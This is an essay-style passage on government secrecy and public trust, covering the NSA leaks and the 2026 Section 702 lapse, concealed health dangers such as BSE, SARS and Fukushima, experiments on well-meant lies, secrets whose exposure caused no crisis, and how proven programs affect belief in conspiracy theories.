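Germans had a better reason than Americans to feel betrayed, because the NSA was spying on an ally. In October 2013 they learned that it had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. In a Pew survey from the spring of 2013, just before the leaks, 81% of Germans believed that the US government respected its own people's personal freedoms. A year later 58% did, but the share with a favorable view of the United States had fallen only from 53% to 51%. The leaks sharply changed a specific belief but not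 the overall opinion. The Pew surveys are stronger evidence than the NSA ratings because they include a reading from before the exposure, though they measure trust in a foreign government, which Germans could not vote out or disobey.

British opinion was calmer, although Snowden's documents also revealed mass surveillance by Britain's own signals agency, GCHQ. In October 2013 the polling company YouGov found that only about a fifth of Britons thought the security services had too many powers. Privacy groups had more success in court. In February 2015 the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies ruled that GCHQ had unlawfully received data from PRISM and another NSA program, because the safeguards had been secret. It considered the sharing lawful from December 2014, after the government described those safeguards in the case. The tribunal therefore objected largely to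 the lack of notice, which Pozen also emphasizes. In 2016 Parliament largely kept the agencies' bulk powers and set them out in a published law.

### The renewal fight of 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the legal basis for PRISM, survived the Snowden affair. It let the NSA and other agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. There were 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to these targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

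Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Legislators therefore had to revisit the law every few years. They renewed it three times, most recently in April 2024. On June 5, 2026, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block another extension in the Senate, as CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported. The House rejected a short extension on June 11, and the law expired the next day. It was the first lapse since 2008, according to a statement by the privacy group EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

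The immediate cause was a dispute over who would run the intelligence agencies. President Donald Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Even John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026, for NPR). Snowden's leaks had helped make Section 702 controversial, but distrust of one appointee weakened support for renewing it more than 13 years of argument about privacy had.

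The surveillance continued after the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need to get a separate order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

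In November, supporters of the law tried to revive it before a new Congress with Democratic majorities took office in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said it would be "a very different 702" if they waited, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). One Republican senator wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organizations objected in a letter, which the group describes in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Wyden, who had questioned Clapper in 2013, was still asking for major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them. By November 18, Congress had not decided whether the defense bill would include the renewal. The warrant requirement reformers want would apply only to searches for Americans' messages, so it would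 not give any new protection to the foreigners whose communications PRISM was built to collect.

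## Hiding health dangers to prevent panic

The NSA kept its programs secret mainly to stop terrorists and foreign governments from learning how to evade them. Officials who hide health dangers often argue instead that the news itself would hurt people.

Suppose a health minister learns that a common food may carry a fatal disease. If she says that scientists don't know yet, that is *honest uncertainty*. If she denies the danger because she believes panic would harm people more than the food would, that is *paternalistic deception*. If she denies it to protect exports or her own job, that is *self-serving concealment*. If she says the food is safe because she wrongly believes it is, she has made a mistake but hasn't deceived anyone. Officials often have several motives at once, and those who were protecting themselves have a reason to say later that they were protecting the public.

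### The case for keeping quiet

A true warning can do more harm than the danger it describes. In October 1995 British regulators announced that newer types of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of blood clots, from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers later linked the scare to about 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the next year. Pregnancy also causes more clots than the pills did.

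Other alarms are false. In 2009, Denmark introduced a vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, and more than 80% of girls were fully vaccinated, according to *Vaccination against HPV*. Journalists then reported on girls who had fallen ill after vaccination, and a 2015 television documentary suggested that the vaccine was to blame. Coverage fell by 55%, *Vaccine confidence* reports, although no evidence showed that the vaccine was unsafe. Danish health professionals responded with facts about safety but did not win parents back.

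In one of these episodes the danger was small, and in the other the evidence didn't support it. An official who remembers them may reasonably hesitate to announce a danger she isn't sure about, but they are a better argument for explaining risks carefully than for denying serious ones.

### British beef

In November 1986, government vets in Britain identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. A group of experts advised in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. The government banned brains, spinal cords and other risky parts from human food that year. In public, ministers stressed the first half of the advice. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras in 1990. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said in late 1995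 that there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that he later regretted this statement. On March 20, 1996, Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of CJD, a fatal brain disease, and that they had most likely caught it from cattle with BSE.

An inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, found in October 2000 that the government had not deliberately lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But ministers and civil servants had run a mistaken campaign of reassurance to prevent a consumer panic and protect beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. The case therefore combined an honest mistake with paternalistic and self-serving motives.

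Officials did much of the deceiving by leaving things out. According to The Independent, Phillips complained that they repeatedly told people beef was safe without always explaining that this depended on removing the dangerous parts. They also didn't say that people might have eaten infected meat before the ban. The Meat and Livestock Commission, which promoted British meat, went further, suggesting in 1990 that the precautions had been unnecessary, according to Driver (2000) in *BSE*. Such reassurance can be dangerous because a slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule is just for show has little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord.

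After Dorrell's announcement, beef sales fell by roughly two fifths, and the European Union banned British beef exports within a week. Shoppers went back to beef over the next few years. Phillips concluded that the public had felt betrayed and had lost confidence in what the government said about risk. He didn't measure this loss, and there is little sign of it in surveys of general trust in government. In the annual British Social Attitudes survey, about a quarter of people trusted the government in 1994, and only slightly fewer did in 1996.

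The damage to trust in agencies was probably greater. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both food safety and farmers' interests, and in 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. FWi's *BSE mandarins off the hook* (2000) reported that the government had decided not to discipline any civil servants. Some commentators also blamed BSE for parents later ignoring official assurances about the MMR vaccine, but false claims that the vaccine caused autism could be enough to explain this.

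### SARS in China

SARS, a severe pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. In January, experts sent the provincial government a top secret report about it. Under Chinese rules, a new epidemic was a state secret until the health ministry announced it.

The silence did not keep people calm. In early February, text messages about a "fatal flu" reached millions of phones, and crowds bought up vinegar and herbal medicine, hoping to protect themselves. On February 11 officials admitted to 305 cases and five deaths but said the outbreak was under control. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

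On April 3 Zhang Wenkang, the health minister, said that Beijing had 12 cases and that China was safe to visit. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of 60 patients in one military hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his account. *Time* magazine published it on April 8. On April 20 the government raised Beijing's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339 and removed Zhang and the city's mayor.

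The exposure set off something like the panic officials had feared. Many migrant workers and students left Beijing, shoppers emptied supermarkets, and residents of a town near Tianjin wrecked a school they thought would house SARS patients. But the government had just multiplied its figure by nine, so people had good reason to suspect the truth was even worse. The shops soon restocked, most people in Beijing complied with strict quarantines, and the outbreak was over by July.

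Trust is hard to measure in a country where people may be afraid to criticize the government. The government faced no visible crisis of legitimacy, perhaps partly because the leadership quickly gave people two replaceable officials to blame. Officials also seem to have hidden the danger largely for self-serving reasons. The Communist Party was installing new leaders that winter, and officials did not want to disturb the handover or frighten away investors. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people react to a sincere attempt to protect them.

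### The word "meltdown"

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Unlike Soviet officials after Chernobyl, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not hide the accident, because television showed the reactor buildings exploding. But according to the Associated Press, TEPCO described three reactors as having "core damage" for two months, although it knew the damage was much worse than the phrase implied. Within three days of the tsunami, TEPCO had told the authorities that a simulation showed damage to between 25% and 55% of the fuel in two reactors. Its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the fuel, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company*.

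The manual's definition became public only in February 2016. TEPCO then asked three lawyers to investigate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They reported in June that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president in 2011, had told staff not to say "meltdown". The Japan Times (2016) reported that the lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had pressured him. But they could not explain how, and they had not interviewed Naoto Kan, then prime minister, or his chief spokesman, Yukio Edano. Both men denied that the government had pressured Shimizu, according to Fairewinds' *Tepco head apologizes for 3/11 ban issued on 'meltdown'*. TEPCO (2016) apologized, and its new president told reporters, "I would say it was a cover-up" (Associated Press).

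This was a fairly shallow secret. A spokesman for the nuclear regulator had said on the second day that a meltdown was possible, and foreign experts openly discussed one. The government did more harm by withholding forecasts of where the wind would carry the radiation. Without them, people from the town of Namie fled to a district in its path. Goshi Hosono, an aide to Kan, later said that officials had feared causing a panic. That motive makes withholding the forecasts the clearest example of paternalistic deception in the three cases.

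Fear of radiation could also be deadly. Dozens of frail patients died during or soon after a chaotic evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes near the plant. But officials had ordered that evacuation, so the deaths show the danger of poor planning more than that of informing the public.

The public relations firm Edelman surveyed well-educated, well-paid Japanese people in late 2011. In a year, their trust in the government had fallen from 51% to 25%, and their trust in energy companies from 75% to 29%. These are among the largest falls in any of the cases, but they came more than four years before the lawyers' report. People were reacting to both the accident and the confused information about it, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

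### Do people panic?

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying disasters around 1950, used "panic" to mean fear so strong that people lose control of themselves and flee without thinking of anyone else. He and his colleagues rarely found this, even in terrible disasters. On September 11, 2001, for example, thousands of people walked down the stairs of the World Trade Center, many helping strangers, and nearly everyone below the floors the planes hit got out alive. In *Elite Panic*, Schneier quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit, who thinks such research gave sociologists an "enormous confidence in human nature".

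The people in charge may be a bigger problem. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, proposed that elites can fear a panic, cause one, or panic themselves. Officials in Guangdong arguably did the first two, because their fear of alarming people left the public with only rumors. Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive". It rests on examples, including the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and doesn't show how often officials overreact. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* presents elite panic as a distrust of the public that makes leaders restrict information, but the British government could worry about beef exports without distrusting the public.

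The research on panic is also mostly about sudden physical dangers, such as fires and earthquakes. A report about beef doesn't cause a stampede. British officials feared instead that people would stop buying it, and in 1996 many did. That was reasonable, since a shopper who bought chicken instead gave up very little to avoid a fatal disease. The women who stopped taking the pill in 1995 didn't panic in Quarantelli's sense either, yet some of them ended up worse off. Officials can therefore be right that a warning will do harm even if they are wrong to expect panic.

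### What openness costs

Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks can also make people less willing to accept it. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this in experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read specific information about its good or bad features. Those who read about the drawbacks were less willing to accept the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. The vague message didn't increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

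The vague message reduced trust even though nobody had exposed a deception. But the experiments measured people's reactions to a text, not their trust years later. In an epidemic, lower acceptance can lead to deaths within weeks, while the benefit of higher trust may come only in the next emergency.

Officials can also overstate doubt. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports that messages stressing uncertainty lowered people's intention to vaccinate. Reading such a message also reduced trust in the health authority (University of Copenhagen, 2026). The message emphasized uncertainty on a point where scientists broadly agree, whereas Petersen and colleagues described actual features of a vaccine, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. Exaggerating doubt seems to damage trust, even though admitting a real drawback seems to build it.

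Poor communication about one vaccine may affect trust in others. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that key information had been missing. But these people were explaining their own attitudes after the fact, and some may have been skeptical all along.

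### Experiments on well-meant lies

Lying to people for their benefit can make them more trusting. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, told 121 people that a partner would report how a coin had landed, and asked them to guess the result. Afterward they learned that a correct guess paid the partner $2 and them nothing, while a wrong guess paid the partner $1.75 and them $1. A partner who lied had therefore given up 25 cents to help them. Each participant then received a dollar to keep or pass to the same partner. A passed dollar grew to $3, and the partner could return half or keep everything. Among participants whose partner had lied, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose partner had been honest.

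The honest partners in this game were also the selfish ones, so the results make lying look better than it is. When the researchers varied honesty and intentions separately, lying itself had no effect on whether people passed the money, but good intentions had a large effect. In a different game, which tested whether people would rely on a partner's word without checking it, even well-meant lies reduced trust. People may therefore believe that a health minister means well and still not believe her next announcement, and during an epidemic she most needs them to believe what she says.

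The lies in the coin game also had an obvious benefit, since everyone prefers a dollar to nothing. Officials can rarely be so sure what people would want. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) reports seven experiments, run with Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg, on lies whose benefit was a matter of opinion. In one, a lie gave the participant either a safer gamble with a small prize or a riskier one with a larger prize. Participants rated a liar's moral character at 3.6 out of 7 and an honest partner's at 4.9. When the lie doubled their lottery tickets instead, they rated the liar slightly above the honest partner.

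People resented the uncertain lies because they doubted that the liar meant well, felt that the lie had violated their autonomy, and thought that the liar had misjudged what they wanted. In another experiment, participants said in advance whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Even those who got the option they preferred were less satisfied if a lie had produced it. So officials cannot count on forgiveness just because their deception turned out well.

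Explaining the motive helped only a little. Some partners added a message saying they had tried to get the outcome they thought the participant would want. This raised the liars' moral rating from 4.3 to 4.7, but participants still took just as much money from them as a punishment. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* slightly overstates the research when it reports that such explanations did not improve a liar's moral standing. The explanation also made little difference in a later experiment with imagined lies by a friend, a coworker and a doctor.

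The stakes in these studies were small, and in the games the supposed partner was a computer. People might forgive more if a lie had saved their lives, or much less if it had killed a relative. Still, the results fit the historical cases. People think somewhat better of a deceiver if they believe the intention was good, but ministers who were also protecting beef exports would struggle to convince them of that. A good intention does much less to make people accept what the deceiver did or believe the next reassurance.

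Knowing what the other person wanted helped more. In the experiment with imagined lies, participants judged a liar less harshly if they had already discussed their wishes with that person. A doctor can ask a patient in advance how much she wants to hear about her chances. A government could hold a public debate about when officials may play down a danger, but then everyone would know that an official reassurance might be false.

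## Exposed secrets that caused no crisis

Officials who hide something for people's own good often hope that people will agree with them later, and sometimes people do. *Approval after the fact* means that people learn something was hidden and judge that they would have accepted the secrecy. This differs from being pleased with the result, since someone can be glad that a secret weapon ended a war and still think Congress should have known about it. It also differs from indifference, although the two are hard to tell apart because neither leads to protests.

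Historians write more about exposures that caused outrage, and those exposures also produce more hearings, lawsuits and polls to study. Suppose a hundred secret programs come to light and ten cause a scandal. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that exposure always destroys trust, even though the other ninety caused no scandal. Nobody knows the real proportion, but cases with a mild reaction can at least suggest why some exposures do less damage than others.

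### The atomic bomb and the codebreakers

On August 6, 1945, hours after an American plane dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, President Harry Truman announced that the United States had secretly spent $2 billion developing it. The Manhattan Project had employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction, and few of them knew what they were making. Most members of Congress had funded the project without knowing its purpose; officials briefed only a few leaders, in 1944. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about one of the plants and dropped the matter at the request of the secretary of war.

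Few Americans objected. Gallup found that month that 85% approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. Gallup asked about the bomb, not the secrecy, so the result is only indirect evidence that people approved of the secrecy after the fact. But most people expected their government to hide new weapons from Germany and Japan, and the war ended within days of the announcement.

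Officials on the same project hid the bomb mainly from enemies, but they also kept secrets from the people affected, and people resented those secrets when they came out. After the first test of the bomb, in New Mexico, the Army said that an ammunition dump had exploded, and it did not warn people living downwind about fallout. The project's doctors also began the plutonium injections without telling the patients, which caused a scandal almost fifty years later.

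Britain's wartime codebreaking stayed secret for much longer. At the operation's peak, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, a country house northwest of London, reading German messages enciphered on machines such as Enigma. Many never told their husbands or wives what they had done. In 1974 F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, described the operation in *The Ultra Secret*. The public was mostly fascinated and proud. Historians began to revise their accounts of the war, and the house later became a museum.

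Winterbotham also claimed in his book that Winston Churchill had learned from decoded messages that German bombers would attack Coventry in November 1940, and had let the raid happen to protect the secret. The raid killed more than 500 people. Historians who examined the records found that the messages had not identified Coventry as the target in time. If Winterbotham had been right, people in Coventry might have thought very differently about Bletchley Park.

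### The Greenbrier bunker and neutral Sweden

On May 31, 1992, the journalist Ted Gup revealed in the *Washington Post* that the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, had a bunker where Congress could meet during a nuclear war. Builders had dug it around 1960, using the construction of a new hotel wing as cover. For thirty years government employees had maintained it while posing as the hotel's television repairmen. The bunker could not have survived a direct hit, so it depended on secrecy, and Gup's article made it useless. The government gave it up, and the hotel now sells tours.

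Taxpayers could have resented paying for a bunker that would save legislators and not their constituents. But the Soviet Union had collapsed five months earlier, and the bunker had never hurt anyone. Some critics faulted Gup for publishing the story. Without a poll, it is hard to tell whether the public approved of the bunker or was indifferent to it.

Sweden's secret was more serious because it contradicted what leaders had told voters. They had said the country would stay neutral in any war between NATO and the Soviet Union. In February 1994 a government commission reported that between 1949 and 1969 a small group of politicians and officers had prepared to receive Western military help if the Soviet Union attacked. They had lengthened runways that Western bombers could use and arranged communications with NATO members Norway and Denmark.

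Some Swedes had suffered from the deception. In June 1952 a Soviet fighter shot down a Swedish military plane over the Baltic, killing all eight men on board. They had been eavesdropping on the Soviet military, but the government said they were on a training flight, and officials did not admit the truth to the men's families for decades.

Critics accused former leaders of hypocrisy, but voters did not obviously punish their party. The Social Democrats, who had governed throughout the period the commission studied, won the September 1994 election with 45% of the vote, up from 38% in 1991. Sweden had just been through a severe recession, which probably mattered far more to voters than secrets from the 1950s, so the result shows only that the disclosure did not keep the party out of office.

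Another Swedish secret, also kept under the Social Democrats, caused much more anger. In 1973 two journalists exposed IB, an intelligence agency that had spied on Communists and other left-wing Swedes. It became one of the country's best-known political scandals. People may have been angrier because the agency spied on Swedes, but the government also had the journalists imprisoned for espionage, which would have angered people whoever the targets were.

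### Britain's secret relocation of Afghans

A recent British case is harder to classify. In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The official thought the spreadsheet contained 150 names, but it covered 18,714 applicants. The ministry found out about the leak in August 2023, when details from the spreadsheet appeared online. John Healey, who became defense secretary in July 2024, eventually told Parliament about it in his *Oral Statement on Afghan data breach*.

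The ministry feared that publicity would lead the Taliban, who had retaken power in 2021, to obtain the list and kill people on it. It asked for an injunction, and on September 1, 2023, a judge granted a *superinjunction*, which also forbids people to reveal that the order exists. In Pozen's terms, the court was protecting a deep secret. The government then created a secret route to Britain for people on the list who did not qualify under the existing scheme. In December 2023 the route covered about 200 applicants and their families. By October 2024 it covered about 3,000 applicants, or 24,000 people in all, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a parliamentary inquiry.

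Judges were almost the only outsiders who could challenge the secrecy. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) says that Mr Justice Chamberlain, who reviewed the order, warned that it had created a "scrutiny vacuum". In May 2024 he decided to lift it. He thought the order probably protected the people Britain planned to relocate, but probably did more harm than good to the larger number Britain would leave behind. He also objected to ministers committing several billion pounds without public debate. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision that July.

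The order did not prevent ministers from informing Parliament. According to Healey, they chose not to because publicity would increase the risk. Forces News' *Watchdog to investigate intelligence community's role over Afghan data breach* reported that ministers did not brief the Intelligence and Security Committee either, though its members routinely read secret material. An appeal judge had suggested in June 2024 that the committee might be told, but Prospect's *I know how democracy dies in darkness* says the ministry's lawyer dismissed the idea. Voters elected a new government that July without knowing that the old one had started the scheme.

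The secrecy ended after Healey asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant, to reassess the danger. Rimmer concluded in 2025 that the Taliban had plenty of other information about former officials and were unlikely to target people merely for being on the list. Chamberlain lifted the order on July 15. Healey apologized for the leak and stopped accepting new people through the secret route.

The next day YouGov (2025) asked 4,855 British adults about the secrecy. According to UnHerd, 49% agreed that the government was right to try to keep the leak secret because evacuating the Afghans was more important. 20% said it was wrong to keep the secret for so long, and that telling the public mattered more even if it put the Afghans in greater danger. This is the most direct evidence in any of the five cases that people approved of a secret after it was exposed.

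But the wording favored the government. Respondents had to choose between secrecy and Afghan lives, and the question left out the cost, Parliament's exclusion and Rimmer's doubts about the danger. They were not asked whether they trusted the ministry. Most were also judging a risk to other people. Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter for British forces, told a parliamentary inquiry that "panic spread through our community" when the news came out. In a survey of 231 people whose data had leaked, 63% said the government had taken too long to tell them.

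Inquiries have been more critical than the public was. In November 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the ministry for failing to track what the secret route cost. The ministry estimated about £850 million, but the committee had not seen enough evidence to give government auditors confidence in that figure, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. In *Shifting heaven and earth* (July 2026), the House of Commons Defence Committee accepted that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, according to AfghanEvac. But it found that the secrecy had lasted far too long and had damaged trust among the Afghans and the British public, and it said future governments should not treat the case as a precedent.

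The committee also thought someone should have reassessed the danger much sooner. Rimmer had worked in secret, which limited the evidence he could gather. The committee heard from more witnesses than he did that the Taliban were still targeting people linked to Britain. The committee did not settle whether the Taliban had used the list. Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026) calls 49 deaths "confirmed" in its headline, but the article attributes the link between those deaths and the leak to academics.

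The case counts as a mild exposure if judged by the British public's reaction in July 2025. There was no legitimacy crisis, and more than twice as many people defended the secrecy as condemned it. But nobody has shown that the people the secret was meant to protect approved of it, and the case does not count as mild if their approval is the test. The order also hid an embarrassing mistake by the ministry that asked for it, so the secrecy served the ministry's interests even if officials sincerely wanted to save lives.

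### Secrecy and success in experiments

In real cases, public opinion mixes views of the secrecy with views of the outcome. In *Why So Secretive*, the political scientist Rachel Myrick separated the two in three experiments, each on about 1,000 American adults. Participants read about an invented foreign crisis, such as rebels trying to overthrow a dictator who tortured people. In this example, the US government helped the rebels and either informed the American public or kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

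In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points before people knew the outcome, but by less than 0.2 afterward. Success raised approval by 1.2 points. Across the three experiments, success affected approval 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did. Secrecy lowered approval more when participants read that military experts had said it would make no difference to the operation, but success still had the larger effect.

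Myrick concludes that Americans are willing to trade secrecy for success. Her estimates suggest a more lukewarm reaction, since successful secret operations scored only slightly above 4, the middle of the scale. The operations in the stories were also easy to forgive, because no Americans died and the many civilians who did were foreigners. The experiments therefore help explain the reaction to the Manhattan Project better than they predict how people would respond to a secret program that had targeted them.

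The reason for the secrecy matters too. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) found that people disliked secrecy in general but considered it more acceptable if it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Officials had that last motive when they classified the radiation experiments.

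### What separates these cases from the scandals

| Secret | Directed against | Known harm to the country's own people | Time hidden | Outsiders who could object | Did it work? | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany and Japan | Little known in 1945 | About 3 years | A few leaders of Congress | Yes | As the war ended |
| Bletchley Park | Germany and its allies | None proven | About 35 years | Almost none | Yes | 29 years after the war |
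| Greenbrier bunker | Soviet attack | None | About 30 years | A few leaders of Congress | Never needed | Just after the Cold War |
| Swedish cooperation with NATO countries | Soviet attack | Deaths of eight airmen | 25 years or more | Almost none | Never tested | After the Cold War |
| Afghan relocation | Taliban reprisals | Financial cost | Nearly 2 years | Judges, but not Parliament | Disputed | While still running |

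These cases differ from the scandals most clearly in their targets and the harm they did. All five secrets were meant to defeat or guard against foreigners, and few citizens could point to an injury when they came out. By contrast, the FBI's targets under COINTELPRO, the men in the Tuskegee study and the people the CIA drugged were victims of their own governments. Success is a weaker explanation for the lack of a crisis. It probably helped the reception of the Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park, but the Greenbrier bunker and the Swedish plans were never tested in a war.

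The other features explain less. Bletchley Park stayed secret for almost as long as the Tuskegee study. A long delay before disclosure didn't prevent anger over the plutonium injections, even though most of the patients were dead by then. Most of the mild cases had little oversight. A secret court and congressional committees supervised the NSA's telephone program, which is more oversight than Bletchley Park had, but the program still caused a long political fight.

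Even the target of a secret program is an imperfect guide to how people will react when it is exposed. Gladio and Switzerland's P-26 were also meant for use against foreign invaders, and both caused scandals, although many Italians suspected that Gladio had been used against them. The NSA collected Americans' own telephone records, yet views of the agency hardly changed. Reactions to secrets aimed at outsiders may also look mild partly because pollsters seldom question the outsiders. Gallup, for example, did not ask the people of Hiroshima what they thought of the Manhattan Project.

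Who reveals a secret could also matter. Truman announced the bomb himself, a government commission reported on Sweden's plans, and Healey told Parliament about the Afghans. Only Gup's article on the Greenbrier was a straightforward journalistic exposure. COINTELPRO and the Tuskegee study, by contrast, came out through stolen or leaked documents. If governments are readier to reveal secrets they expect people to forgive, the target might matter less than it seems.

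Five cases cannot settle this. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. The features also tend to occur together, because a wartime secret usually has a foreign target, an obvious purpose and a clear result. Only the Afghan case has a poll about the secrecy itself. A better test would start from a complete list of exposed programs, regardless of how people reacted, but historians are most likely to miss the programs that caused the least reaction.

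## How proven secret programs make false conspiracy theories more believable

Exposing a real secret program can do harm, even without causing a crisis, if it leads people to believe in programs that never existed. Someone who learns what government doctors did in the Tuskegee study has good reason to trust government doctors less, but that doesn't make every rumor about them true. *Warranted suspicion* means raising one's estimate of what officials might do as much as the evidence supports. People who believe a false conspiracy theory go further and accept a specific claim that the evidence doesn't support.

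### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 government agencies, of which 100 are willing to harm citizens in secret. Journalists eventually expose a harmful secret program at half of the willing agencies (50) and at 1% of the others (nine), where perhaps a single official broke the rules. Of these 59 agencies, 50 are willing. So someone who thinks an agency has a 10% chance of being willing should raise that to about 85% after journalists expose such a program there.

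Now suppose there is a rumor about a different program, which 2% of willing agencies would run and no others would. Before the exposure, the rumor would be true of two agencies in 1,000, or 0.2%. Afterward, it would be true of one of the 59, or 1.7%. In symbols:

P(willing, given the exposure) = (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

P(rumor, given the exposure) ≈ 0.85 × 0.02 ≈ 0.017

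This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The exposure makes the rumor more than eight times as likely, but the rumor is still very probably false. The 85% is the chance that the agency is willing, not the chance that the rumor is true. Even someone certain that the agency is willing should give the rumor only a 2% chance, unless she has evidence about the rumored program itself.

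However, a general suspicion can be reasonable even if each particular rumor is improbable. If 50 such rumors are going around, and a willing agency would decide on each program independently, there is about a 54% chance that at least one rumor is true. People do seem to judge general suspicions and specific theories differently. In *Semantic and Causal Relations Between the Conspiracy Mentality and Belief in Conspiracy*, Trella, Sutton and Douglas (2024) asked 251 British adults how likely both kinds of claim were to be true. Participants rated general claims, such as that the public never hears about many important events, much higher than specific theories, such as that the US military hides alien spacecraft at Area 51, a secret base in Nevada.

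The 2% in the example should rise if the exposed program closely resembles the rumored one. Official denials also become less useful after an exposure, because an agency willing to harm people in secret would presumably also deny it.

### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

By early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with that of his sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to vaccinate local children against hepatitis B but didn't tell the workers about the espionage. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA from the compound. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the *Guardian* revealed the ruse on July 11.

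Rumors about vaccines were common before the CIA's ruse. According to *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio*, several states in northern Nigeria banned polio vaccination in 2003 after rumors that it was a Western plot to make Muslim children infertile. Militants in northwestern Pakistan imposed a similar ban in 2007. The ruse then showed that one vaccination team really had been working for spies. The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist armed group, used this to support claims that vaccinators were spies and that the vaccine caused infertility. In June 2012, it issued a religious edict citing Afridi's case as proof that "polio agents could also be spies".

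Parents now had some reason to suspect a vaccinator of spying, but much less reason to think that polio drops would make their daughters infertile, since Afridi's vaccines were safe as far as anyone knows.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured how parents reacted, using a government survey covering 18,795 children up to two years old. The paper counted a vaccination only if the interviewer had seen it on the child's card. Most parents who have a child vaccinated against polio do so within three months of the birth, so the paper compared children born after the *Guardian* article with children born before March 2011, whose parents had mostly decided before the news.

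They then compared the change between these two groups across districts with different levels of support for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 elections. Parents in districts with more support were more likely to hear the Taliban's message and to believe it. This method, called *difference in differences*, involves one fewer subtraction than the triple difference Alsan and Wanamaker used for Tuskegee. The table shows how much further vaccination fell for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support. A standard deviation measures how much districts typically differed in that support.

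| First dose of vaccine | Average share vaccinated | Additional fall |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42% | 5.8 points |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45% | 5.4 points |
| Measles | 28% | 5.4 points |
| All three | 25% | 5.7 points |

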